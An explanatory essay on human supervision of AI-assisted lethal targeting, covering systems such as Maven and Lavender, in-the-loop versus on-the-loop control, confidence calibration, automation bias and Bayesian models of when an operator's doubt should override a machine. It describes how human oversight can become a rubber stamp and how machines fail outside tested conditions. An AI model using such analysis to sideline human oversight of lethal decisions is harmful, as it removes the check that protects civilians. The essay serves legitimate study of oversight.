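# Human Supervision of Lethal Autonomous Decisions: When an Operator's Doubt Should Override a Machine's Clear Result

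## The decision, the supervisor and the machine

Human supervision of lethal autonomous decisions means giving a person, called the supervisor or operator, the authority to approve, stop or change an attack that a machine proposes or carries out. In *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) point out that the US Patriot and Aegis air defence systems of the 1980s could already engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched that mode on. Newer software searches images and intercepted messages for vehicles, buildings and people, attaches a label and often a number to what it finds, and passes the result to someone who has to decide.

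US forces used the Maven Smart System, a military platform built by Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, reported from documents seen by Bloomberg that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April that opens the way to wider use of AI in designating targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, wrote in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. In September witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Both statements can be true, since a person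 can approve every strike and still have little influence over any of them. The supervisor's influence matters most when the machine's result is clear and the supervisor doubts it.

### From sensor to weapon

During an exercise on a summer evening in 2020, soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps at a command post in North Carolina reviewed satellite images that a program had just scanned for targets. The program marked a decommissioned tank and prompted them to confirm the target. They judged the marking correct, and the system sent a message to a truck-mounted rocket launcher. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) recounts the exercise from Bloomberg's reporting.

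Suppose a similar system, in a real war, marks a truck as an enemy rocket launcher with a confidence score of 94 per cent. The supervisor notices that the tubes on the truck bed have different lengths, as irrigation pipes might. The steps around this hypothetical case follow actual practice. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* lists the US Air Force's six steps of an attack as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

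A satellite or drone photographs the truck, and the picture joins a large stream of other data. GZERO Media (2026), citing the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, reports that Maven takes in more than 179 data feeds. A person can intervene at this point by asking for another image, from a different angle or an hour later.

A classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, then compares the image with the patterns it has learned and produces the label "rocket launcher" and the score. An analyst can reject the label or check it against other intelligence. US doctrine includes a procedure for this called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that vetting is optional, although a former senior intelligence official told the LA Times that skipping it on the first day of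 a new campaign would be unthinkable.

After classification, the truck goes on a list of targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven ranks targets, finds the friendly unit best placed to strike each one, and proposes munitions and a direction of attack. Commanders used to consult eight or nine systems for this; now they can go from identifying a target to acting on it by clicking on one screen. A commander can still take the truck off the list, choose a smaller munition or wait. But unless someone has attached the image of the odd tubes or a note about them, the commander sees only a label, a priority and a proposed weapon.

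Once the commander approves, the order goes to the unit that will fire, and its crew may be the last people able to object. Operators can still redirect some weapons in flight, such as the Tomahawk cruise missile (Devitt, 2021, *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*), but nobody can recall an ordinary artillery shell. After the strike, the software processes the damage reports and can produce a new list within minutes.

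A doubt is therefore easiest to resolve early, when it takes only a second photograph, but the pace of the process makes it hard to resolve at all. According to Manson, Maven went from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after the addition of large language models. The army wants the system and its soldiers to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The 18th Airborne Corps has used 20 people to do targeting work that took about 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each decision would get 72 seconds. This is only a rough guide, since not all of those decisions are approvals to strike, but 72 seconds leaves little time to send a drone back to look at some pipes.

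### Weapons, advisers, approval and veto

The same classifier can be part of an autonomous weapon system or a decision-support system. The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09 (DoD, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further operator input. The Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles, meets that definition in its automatic mode. Devitt lists some of the tests the gun applies to a radar contact: whether it is getting closer to the ship, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship, and whether its speed is between a set minimum and maximum.

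A decision-support system, such as Maven, finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the attack to people. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) describe two Israeli examples: Lavender, which gives individual people a risk score, and Gospel, which locates buildings and infrastructure. They argue that decision-support systems and autonomous weapons fail in different ways. The main worry with an autonomous weapon of limited scope is whether it works reliably and predictably. A further worry with software that nominates targets is that people hand over the judgement about who may die while formally keeping it. This distinction is less clear for a supervised autonomous weapon, because its supervisor can defer to the machine just as a user of decision-support software can.

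A human is in the loop when an attack requires that person's active approval, and on the loop when the attack proceeds unless that person stops it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the Pentagon's categories. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, keep a human in the loop. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons put the human on the loop. A weapon that selects and engages targets without supervision leaves the human out of the loop.

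A weapon's hardware often does not determine whether its operator is in the loop or on the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can run a whole mission by itself and which the company has marketed as having an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive described operators making the final call to engage or abort, which puts a human in the loop.

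This choice of procedure determines what happens when a supervisor hesitates over the truck and does nothing. The attack does not happen if the supervisor is in the loop, but it goes ahead if the supervisor is on the loop.

Requiring an operator's approval does not guarantee that the operator exercises judgement. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote the US as telling the United Nations talks on these weapons that an operator who only presses a button by reflex to approve recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". They also divide a weapon into four functions (trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility), each of which can be more or less autonomous. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun, for example, picks out targets with motion detectors, but its operator controls the trigger. The operator first sees what the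 detectors have singled out.

### What the score means

A confidence score is the number a system attaches to its own result. An image classifier typically computes a value between 0 and 1 for each label it knows, and the display shows the highest one as a percentage. Whether that percentage deserves belief depends on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. In symbols, a system is well calibrated if

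P(result is correct | score = s) = s

for every score s that it gives. Of a hundred vehicles that such a system labels "rocket launcher" at 94 per cent, about ninety-four are rocket launchers. The score gives no help in picking out the other six. People can be well or badly calibrated too: a supervisor who feels "fairly sure" a hundred times has a track record, whether or not anyone has kept it.

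Calibration can fail when conditions change. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target recogniser that had started with data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Its operators then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article in Defense One, reports Simpson's account that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" while its stated confidence was 90 per cent. He blamed the training data. These are round numbers from a talk about one experimental program, so they illustrate how large the gap can be but are weak evidence of its usual size.

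How easily a supervisor can check a score also depends on what the label claims. A second person can check the label "rocket launcher" by looking at the object. Lavender's score, according to Wood and colleagues, is an inference that a person poses a threat, drawn from data such as calling patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address. A supervisor who doubts that score has much less to look at.

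### When the supervisor and the machine differ

The machine either reports a target or does not, and the supervisor is either convinced that there is one or unconvinced, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Supervisor convinced it is a target | Supervisor unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Machine reports a target | The attack normally goes ahead. A mistake that both share passes unnoticed. | An attack is ready, with a score behind it, and the supervisor's doubt is the only thing against it. |
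| Machine reports no target | An attack requires the supervisor to override the machine and fire. | Neither gives a reason to attack. |

A supervisor and a machine can agree and both be wrong, because they may depend on the same bad information. Klare reports that, according to a preliminary US assessment, intelligence maps failed to show that a building in Minab, Iran, had been converted to civilian use. The building was a school, and a missile strike on it killed over 170 people. A supervisor relying on those maps would have had no reason to doubt the target.

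When the software finds nothing and the supervisor wants to fire, the supervisor has a positive belief and must take a deliberate step to act on it. When both are negative, nobody is about to shoot. The hard case, and so the central one, is the truck, where the machine reports a target and the supervisor is unsure. The supervisor cannot say that it is a farm vehicle and has only a detail that does not fit to set against a figure of 94 per cent. The result of doing nothing depends on whether the supervisor is in or on the loop. An attack on the wrong truck cannot be undone, and a real launcher left alone may fire.

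Supervisors can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output more than its accuracy or the other evidence warrants. Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that it will make approving targets a formality. Wood and colleagues add that the way a display frames a recommendation can make people more likely to accept it, even when the decision is formally theirs alone. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative. A supervisor who has distrusted the system since seeing it mistake a bus for a launcher last week may have this aversion.

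Both definitions depend on how reliable the machine is, so an observer cannot diagnose either fault from a single decision. A supervisor who approves ninety-nine recommendations in a hundred may be biased, or may have very good software. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated in March 2026, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and under 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. On those figures, an analyst who often disagreed with the software would usually have been right to do so. The software has changed since, and disagreeing as often with a better system would be aversion.

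### Four things a supervisor can doubt

The unequal tubes raise a doubt about what the object is. Classifiers are built to identify objects, and a high score from a well-calibrated one is real evidence. But enemies try to corrupt that evidence, and the Pentagon's directive lists decoys and spoofing among the causes of failure. Devitt describes a subtler case, in which a tank crew aims at a building and a data feed warns of civilians in front of it. An adversary has forged the feed, but by coincidence civilians really are there. The crew's belief is true even though its evidence is worthless. A doubt about what an object is can therefore be a doubt about where the information came from, and a second screen showing the same feed can't resolve it.

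An operator may have a different doubt if the truck is a launcher but the situation around it has changed. The crew may have climbed down with their hands up, or lie wounded beside it, or a child may have walked over to look. The label is still correct in each case, and a classifier trained to recognise vehicles will keep giving it. Devitt considers a child who enters a targeted building after launch, and suggests that a missile able to detect this and abort would prevent harm. Its designers would need to have foreseen the event and trained the system to detect it. Just Security describes a slower change, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier, and the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the commander's approval still covers a search for single tanks that supposedly belonged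 to that formation.

The supervisor may also be certain about the object and the scene but doubt whether the attack is lawful or proportionate, because the expected harm to civilians may be excessive compared with the gain from destroying one launcher. Devitt cites critics who hold that autonomous weapons cannot track the reasoning about necessity and proportionality that the law requires. She thinks machines may come to handle many aspects of distinction and proportionality, and eventually perhaps necessity, faster and more comprehensively than people. Even if she is right, a score for "rocket launcher" contains none of that reasoning. Air Force Times reports that Maven's language model drafts legal justifications for strikes, so the supervisor may find a written argument for attacking already on the screen. Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, in which a young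 Afghan girl herding goats circled a US sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. On Scharre's account, a machine might lawfully have targeted her. The soldiers knew what she was doing and did not shoot. The law of armed conflict presumes that people whose status is in doubt are civilians, but the soldiers' decision did not depend on doubt about her status.

The remaining doubt is whether the machine is working within the conditions its makers tested. A supervisor can have this doubt without any opinion about the truck. Fog, a new sensor, an unfamiliar camera angle or a jammed data link is enough to raise it, and many of these can be noticed before any target appears. Devitt gives the example of a drone that normally combines its own image recognition with a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses communications and has only its own camera, it may no longer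 have sufficient grounds to attack and may have to withdraw. This doubt also affects the identification of the target, because nobody knows how reliable a score of 94 per cent is outside tested conditions. The Pentagon's directive calls for tests to ensure that a weapon which cannot complete an engagement as its operators intended will break off or request more input. This safeguard depends on the weapon detecting its own difficulty. A trigger set to a low confidence score would not have activated for most of the Air Force recogniser's errors, and the supervisor would have had to notice that the camera was now pointing straight down.

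## How much weight a supervisor's doubt should carry

A supervisor who doubts a machine's result has two conflicting pieces of evidence. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a way to combine them into one probability, and decision theory gives a way to act on it. Whether the doubt should override the result depends on how often the machine reports targets that are not there, how often this supervisor doubts real targets, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

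The example below continues the truck case, using invented numbers. Of the vehicles the software examines, 20 per cent are lawful targets. The software reports either "target" or "no target" for each vehicle. It reports "target" for 95 per cent of the lawful targets and 5 per cent of everything else. The supervisor sees each vehicle through a separate camera and has doubts about 15 per cent of the lawful targets and 60 per cent of the rest.

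### Combining the two sources

Out of 1,000 vehicles, 200 are lawful targets. The software flags 190 of these and 40 of the other 800, so 83 per cent of the 230 flagged vehicles are lawful targets. On average, the supervisor will doubt 28.5 of the 190 lawful targets and 24 of the 40 wrongly flagged vehicles. Of the 52.5 flagged vehicles that the supervisor doubts, 54 per cent are therefore lawful targets.

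The same calculation is shorter in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how often it occurs when the vehicle is a lawful target, divided by how often it occurs when the vehicle is not. Bayes' theorem then becomes a multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × machine's likelihood ratio × supervisor's likelihood ratio

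- Prior odds: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25
- Machine reports "target": 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, which raises the odds to 4.75 (83 per cent)
- Supervisor has a doubt: 0.15 / 0.60 = 1/4, which lowers the odds to 1.19 (54 per cent)

Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the machine's errors and the supervisor's are independent. This means that the supervisor is no more likely to mistake a non-target vehicle for a target when the machine has done so, and no more likely to miss a real target when the machine has missed it.

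The strength of the supervisor's feeling of doubt does not enter this calculation. A supervisor who doubts almost everything has a likelihood ratio near 1, so those doubts should change very little. Another supervisor might doubt only one real launcher in a hundred but half of the farm trucks. That supervisor's ratio is 1/50, and a single doubt would lower the probability that the object is a launcher from 83 per cent to about 9 per cent. Telling the two supervisors apart requires a record of their past doubts and of what the objects turned out to be.

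When software shows a score, the calculation needs one more step, because a well-calibrated 94 per cent already includes a prior, the share of launchers among the vehicles that the testers used. If half of those were launchers, the score corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 16. Where only one vehicle in five is a launcher, the same image should give about 80 per cent, and a doubt with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 would lower that to about 50 per cent.

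### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability that the vehicle is a lawful target. Attacking risks a false engagement, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false engagement (a false positive). Holding fire risks sparing a real target, at an expected cost of p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of wrongly holding fire (a false negative). Attacking has the lower expected cost when

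p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false engagement is nine times as bad as letting a launcher go, the threshold for attacking is 9/10, or 90 per cent. The supervisor's doubt leaves the probability at 54 per cent, so the supervisor should hold fire. The machine's result alone would not justify an attack either, because it gives only 83 per cent. If the supervisor looks and has no doubt, the likelihood ratio is 0.85/0.40, or about 2.1, which raises the probability to 91 per cent. The attack is therefore justified only if the machine and the supervisor agree. If a false engagement were only three times as bad, the threshold would be 75 per cent, and the supervisor's doubt would be enough to change the decision from attacking to holding fire.

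Now suppose the object is an apparent missile heading for a crowded ship, the error rates are the same, and failing to fire at a real missile is four times as bad as firing at something harmless. The threshold falls to 20 per cent. The same doubt still leaves a 54 per cent probability that the object is a missile, so the supervisor should fire. Only a doubt with a likelihood ratio below 1/19 would justify holding fire.

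Deciding how much worse a false engagement is than a missed target is a value judgement, but the law restricts the commander's choice by limiting what an attacker may trade against civilian lives. The formula is still useful because it makes the judgement explicit. Anyone who approves attacks at 54 per cent is treating a false engagement as only slightly worse than a missed target.

The result for the truck changes if the machine's makers cut false alarms from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Its likelihood ratio becomes 0.95/0.001 = 950, the odds after a "target" result become 237.5, and the probability is 99.6 per cent. The supervisor's doubt lowers this to 98.3 per cent, which is still above the 90 per cent threshold. A supervisor who holds fire here, and on every similar occasion, will spare about 59 real launchers for each vehicle saved from a false engagement. If a false engagement is nine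 times as bad as sparing a launcher, the doubt should not override the machine. It should do so only if its likelihood ratio is below about 1/26, so the conclusion holds for a wide range of estimates of what the doubt is worth.

### A machine outside its tested conditions

The figure of 99.6 per cent depends on the error rates from testing still being accurate. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that they are not, because of fog or a strange camera angle, and that in those conditions the machine reports "target" half the time, whatever is in front of it.

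- Chance of "target" for a lawful target: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905
- Chance of "target" for anything else: 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509
- Likelihood ratio: 0.905 / 0.0509 = 17.8
- Odds: 0.25 × 17.8 = 4.4, which is 82 per cent

Before a human looks at the vehicle, a 10 per cent chance that the machine is outside its tested conditions, and so reporting by coin flip, has already cut its likelihood ratio from 950 to 18. The working machine almost never flags a harmless vehicle, so nearly all the false alarms come from the coin flips. A "target" report also raises the probability that the machine is outside its tested conditions from 10 per cent to about 23 per cent, because a coin flip reports "target" more often than the working machine does.

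| Evidence | Probability of a lawful target | Truck (threshold 90%) | Incoming missile (threshold 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Target", 5% false alarms | 83% | Hold | Fire |
| The same, with a doubt | 54% | Hold | Fire |
| "Target", 0.1% false alarms | 99.6% | Fire | Fire |
| The same, with a doubt | 98.3% | Fire | Fire |
| "Target", 0.1% false alarms, 10% chance of untested conditions | 82% | Hold | Fire |
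| The same, with a doubt | 53% | Hold | Fire |

For the truck, the machine's result alone meets the 90 per cent threshold only if the chance of untested conditions is below about 5 per cent. If the supervisor also doubts what the object is, that chance must be below about 1.1 per cent. A supervisor who knows nothing about trucks but notices that the camera has been moved may therefore have a better reason to stop the attack than one who thinks the tubes look wrong. The coin-flip assumption is also mild, since the experimental Air Force recogniser was right only about a quarter of the time.

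This arithmetic bears on a common way of saving reviewers' time. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes a human-in-the-loop design in which a person reviews only the decisions the machine is uncertain about. That is sensible when the machine's confidence is reliable, because a reviewer's doubt would rarely change the other decisions. But a machine outside its tested conditions can be confident and wrong, and under this design those errors would not reach the one person who might have noticed the fog.

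### Doubts from the same feed, and doubts about something else

Now suppose the supervisor has no separate camera and looks at the same image the software has just classified. The 40 vehicles the software flagged by mistake look like launchers in this image, with its shadows and blur, so they will tend to look like launchers to a person as well. They are no longer a fair sample of harmless vehicles.

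The rule still works if the supervisor's likelihood ratio refers only to vehicles the machine has already flagged. If the supervisor doubts 30 per cent of wrongly flagged vehicles instead of 60, and still doubts 15 per cent of real targets, the ratio is 0.15/0.30 = 1/2. The doubt then lowers the probability that the vehicle is a real target from 83 per cent to 70 instead of 54. If the supervisor doubted wrongly flagged vehicles no more often than real targets, the ratio would be 1 and the doubt would carry no information.

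An analyst's approval also counts for less when the analyst and the software rely on the same image. If the analyst has no doubts after checking that image, the probability that the truck is a valid target rises from 83 to only 85 per cent, which is not enough to attack, whereas a check with a separate camera raised it to 91 per cent, which was enough. A commander who counts "the software flagged it and the analyst agreed" as two confirmations is therefore likely to attack on too little evidence. The effect can be worse when the shared source is wrong, as with a forged feed or an old map.

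The supervisor's errors have to be independent of the machine's, and separate cables do not guarantee that. A person looking at the machine's own image may use something in it that the classifier ignores, such as washing hanging between the tubes. People may also be unusually good at spotting the decoys that fool software. If so, the supervisor doubts wrongly flagged vehicles more often than other harmless ones, and the doubt counts for more than the simple multiplication suggests.

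Some doubts concern matters on which the machine has no evidence. Suppose the classifier is 99.6 per cent reliable about launchers, and the supervisor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the crew beside a detected launcher is surrendering, which would make an attack unlawful. The probability that the target is lawful is then 0.996 × 0.70, or about 70 per cent. Raising the classifier's reliability to 99.9999 per cent would leave that probability at about 70 per cent, because the classifier was not built to recognise surrender.

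### Waiting for another look

So far we have assumed that the supervisor must either attack or hold fire. Often the supervisor can also wait for better evidence, but waiting is useful only if that evidence could change the decision.

In the earlier example, the machine with 5 per cent false alarms and the doubtful look together gave a 54 per cent probability that the target was a launcher. If missing a launcher counts as a loss of 1 and a false engagement as 9, attacking now has an expected loss of 0.46 × 9 = 4.1, and giving up on the target has an expected loss of 0.54. A drone might be able to take a picture from another angle, with independent errors. If an analyst reading it recognises 95 per cent of launchers and mistakes 5 per cent of other vehicles for launchers, a positive reading raises the probability to 96 per cent and the supervisor attacks, while a negative one lowers it to 6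 per cent and the supervisor does not. The picture reduces the expected loss from 0.54 to 0.23, so it is worth up to 0.31, just under a third of the loss from missing a launcher.

Waiting is also risky, since a real launcher may drive off or fire in the meantime. With these numbers, waiting is better than both other choices if the chance of that is below about 60 per cent. For the apparent missile, with the same picture and harms weighted 1 to 4, waiting is the best choice only if the chance of being hit during the delay is below about 16 per cent. The chance will usually be higher than that for a missile a few seconds away, but may not be for one still several minutes out.

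With the 0.1 per cent machine in its tested conditions, another look of the same quality as the supervisor's first would not change the decision. Even if it raised a second, independent doubt, the probability would fall only from 98.3 to 93.7 per cent, and the attack would still go ahead. Looking longer at the same image does not count as another look.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a human check on automated alerts at an Israeli cheese factory. A sensor alerts the control room when one of 30 milk tanks is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. Alerts are correct 99.975 per cent of the time, but about once a month a faulty sensor reports a full tank as empty. Operators estimated that they could tell from memory, with 90 per cent accuracy, whether a tank was empty. At that accuracy,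 an operator's doubt has a likelihood ratio of 1/9 and lowers the probability that the tank is empty only to 99.775 per cent.

The operator can leave the control room for 15 minutes, climb a ladder and look into the tank. Checking an empty tank costs about 750 shekels in delay, while flushing a full one costs about 5,040 on average. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that the tank is empty falls below about 87 per cent, and an ordinary doubt does not lower it nearly that far. The operator should press the button even while suspecting that the alert may be false.

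### How much of the decision is the supervisor's

In the factory, the best operator does whatever the sensor indicates, so one might reasonably ask what the operator is for. Douer and Meyer (2018) built a measure of the human share of responsibility in such decisions in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, and applied it to an autonomous weapon with a person in or on the loop.

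They describe the weapon with signal detection theory, a standard account of how an observer separates a signal from noise. The observer's evidence about an object is a single number. For harmless objects, this number follows a bell curve centred on −d′/2, and for targets, one of the same width centred on +d′/2. The distance d′ between the centres is the observer's sensitivity. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the observer can only guess, while at d′ = 3 they overlap little. The machine and the person each have their own d′ and see different properties of the object. For example, one may see its appearance and the other its electromagnetic signature.

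Because the curves overlap, the observer has to choose a cutoff. Douer and Meyer express it as a likelihood ratio β, above which the observer treats the object as a target. The best value is

β* = [(1 − P) / P] × [(V_TN − V_FP) / (V_TP − V_FN)]

Here P is the probability of a target, and the V terms are the values of a correct refusal, a false engagement, a correct engagement and a missed target. This is the cost threshold from above in another form, with C_FP as the first difference and C_FN as the second.

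A supervisor working with a machine needs two such thresholds, because P depends on the machine's result. In the truck example, with 5 per cent false alarms and a wrongful attack weighted nine times as heavily as a missed target, β* is about 1.9 after "target" and 684 after "no target". The supervisor can approve an attack on a flagged vehicle on mildly favourable evidence, but needs overwhelming evidence to attack one the machine has not flagged.

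The measure itself comes from information theory. Let Y be the machine's result and X the person's decision to engage or abort. The entropy H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) measures how unpredictable the decision is, and H(X|Y) measures how unpredictable it remains to someone who already knows the machine's result. The human share of responsibility is

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Douer and Meyer measure a person's causal responsibility, meaning their unique contribution to the outcome, which is distinct from the duties that an organisation assigns and from legal liability. The measure is 0 if the machine's result always determines what the person does, and 1 if the result gives no clue to what the person will do.

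For the truck, with errors weighted 9 to 1, a supervisor who follows the best policy approves flagged vehicles that raise no doubt and refuses all others. The share is about 26 per cent. For the incoming missile it is zero, because the supervisor should fire on every "target" result and on nothing else. It is also zero for the truck once false alarms drop to 0.1 per cent. Including the 10 per cent chance of untested conditions brings it back to about 26 per cent, because the supervisor's look can again change the decision.

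In the cases Douer and Meyer computed, the human share depends mainly on the ratio of the machine's sensitivity to the person's. When the machine is more than twice as sensitive, the human share is below 20 per cent, and above three times it is close to zero. When the person is three times as sensitive as the machine, the share is nearly total. When the two are equally sensitive, it is 40 to 60 per cent if both are good and 60 to 80 per cent if both are poor, because a poor machine adds little to even a poor observer's judgement.

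The human share rises again when the machine's designers and its operator value the outcomes differently. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the person, a more than tenfold difference between their thresholds raises the human share from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. For example, a machine whose designers feared missing a launcher will flag vehicles readily. A supervisor who fears killing a farmer learns less from its "target" results and should rely on it less, even though it is more sensitive.

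In this model, it makes no difference whether the operator is in the loop or on the loop, because either way the operator combines the same evidence and has the final word. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They expect machines to overtake people at many critical tasks, including telling combatants from non-combatants. Militaries would then have to choose between removing the operator and limiting the machines. Douer and Meyer warn that a compromise between the two could keep operators in place only to satisfy a regulation.

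That conclusion depends on the assumptions. In the main calculation, the person is perfectly rational, knows the machine's error rates, shares its designers' values and has independent information. Conditions are stable, and time is not a factor. Real supervisors often have less time and see the same images as the machine, which would make their contribution smaller still. But assuming stable conditions and known error rates also excludes doubt about untested conditions, which in the truck example was enough to restore the human share from zero. The illustrative costs also matter. Douer and Meyer set the costs of a false engagement and a missed target at a ratio of 2 to 3, which puts the threshold for attack at 40 per cent. They report that other values do not change the general pattern as long as the machine and the person share them.

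### Tests of the model

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions on 60 students, who sorted rectangles into long and short with help from a red or green light. The experiment simulated good or poor eyesight by varying how much the two kinds of rectangle overlapped in length, and paired each with a good or poor aid. The measured human share of the decision was fairly close to the prediction in every combination except poor eyesight with a good aid, where the best policy gave the person 12 per cent and the students took 46. In that case, the students and the aid together had a sensitivity of 2.0, below the 2.3 of the aid alone, so the students would have scored better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light.

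A second experiment with 30 students repeated that result, at 43 per cent. It also confirmed the prediction about differing values. When the aid was set to give many more false alarms, the human share rose to 85 per cent, against a predicted 73. The participants were mostly engineering students judging rectangles for small sums of money. The experiments are decent evidence that the arithmetic describes behaviour in a simple task, but much weaker evidence about behaviour in a targeting cell.

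Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, later relaxed some of the assumptions by modelling decisions in which conditions change over time. They found that the machine's influence depends sharply on the person's ability, so that fatigue can produce what they call a "Responsibility Cliff". A supervisor whose doubts are very valuable at the start of a shift may have little to contribute by the end, even with the same authority and the same screen.

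The claim that being in the loop is equivalent to being on the loop has not held up so well. *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making* (Saad and Meyer, 2025) reports a detection experiment in which 400 people contributed less when they supervised the automation's decisions than when it only advised them. Saad and Meyer had to adapt the model to account for how the machine's role was presented.

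### The rare veto

The main objection to the measure is that it averages over all decisions and ignores how much each one matters. Take the truck software with 0.1 per cent false alarms, which is wrong about roughly 4 of every 1,000 vehicles it flags. Suppose a supervisor correctly vetoes one flagged vehicle in 1,000 and approves the rest. The human share is only about 0.3 per cent, even though the supervisor has prevented nearly a quarter of the false engagements. The share is low because entropy measures how unpredictable the decisions are, and a supervisor who almost always agrees is very predictable. The severity of an error affects the model only through the thresholds, so vetoing a strike on a school raises the measure no more than vetoing one on an empty shed.

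The veto counts for much more under another measure of responsibility. Douer and Meyer discuss Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's model, in which an agent's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the agent's action made the difference. For a supervisor whose refusal stops an attack, N is zero and responsibility is complete. The same is true of a supervisor whose approval was necessary, even if it was a reflex. Douer and Meyer set the model aside because it applies to a known set of actions after the event, while a designer choosing between systems needs to predict average responsibility. That is a fair reason for designers, but it does not help a commander decide whether to keep a person for the few cases in which the machine fails badly.

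Douer and Meyer partly answer the objection in a later paper, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), which measures the human share of responsibility in a single event. They compare the probability based on both sources with the probability that each source would have given alone. The closer the combined figure is to the person's own, the larger the person's share. In their example, 20 per cent of objects are signals and a machine reports "signal", which alone would put the probability of a signal at 72 per cent. The person has seen something about thirty times more likely to appear when an object is noise than when it is a signal, which alone would put the probability at 1 per cent. Together they give 8 per cent, and the human share is 79 per cent, although the machine is more sensitive than the person.

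In that example the person rejects the machine's result and turns out to be wrong. Douer and Meyer still rate the decision as entirely reasonable, because rejecting had an expected value of +7.6 and accepting had one of −8.4. This second measure, reasonableness, takes the stakes into account, but it depends on the units of the payoffs because it compares exponentials of the expected values. Dividing every payoff by 100 changes nothing about the choice, yet it raises the reasonableness of accepting the machine's result from almost zero to about 85 per cent.

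Hindsight complicates any such judgement in practice. At the cheese factory, Douer and colleagues described to five employees a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The one control-room operator among the five thought the action was mostly correct, but the other four held the operator in the case mostly or fully responsible. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022), a laboratory study of pairs, likewise found that observers took too little account of the machine's abilities when judging the person using it.

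But the factory's critics had noticed that the shift supervisor in the story filled the tank only half an hour earlier, and a tank lasts about four hours. The calculation used the operator's usual accuracy of 90 per cent, but the supervisor's fresh memory of this particular tank was much stronger evidence than that average suggests. Calling the supervisor would also have been quicker than a 15-minute trip to the tank.

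## What law and ethics require when there is doubt

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to make the checks available to them and has a further rule for any doubt that remains.

### The rules in Additional Protocol I

The main rules are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a 1977 treaty usually called Additional Protocol I. Article 48 requires the parties to a war to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) quotes a Red Cross commentary that treats this rule as the foundation of the written law of war.

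Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) covers objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as houses, schools and places of worship. An attacker who doubts whether the enemy is using such an object for military action must presume that it is not.

The truck may fall outside the rule for objects. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at the US Military Academy, point out in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of blog posts, that the rule covers only things devoted solely to civilian use, which leaves out means of transport. Article 50(1), however, protects a person who may be a civilian, and the driver is probably a farmer if the tubes are irrigation pipes.

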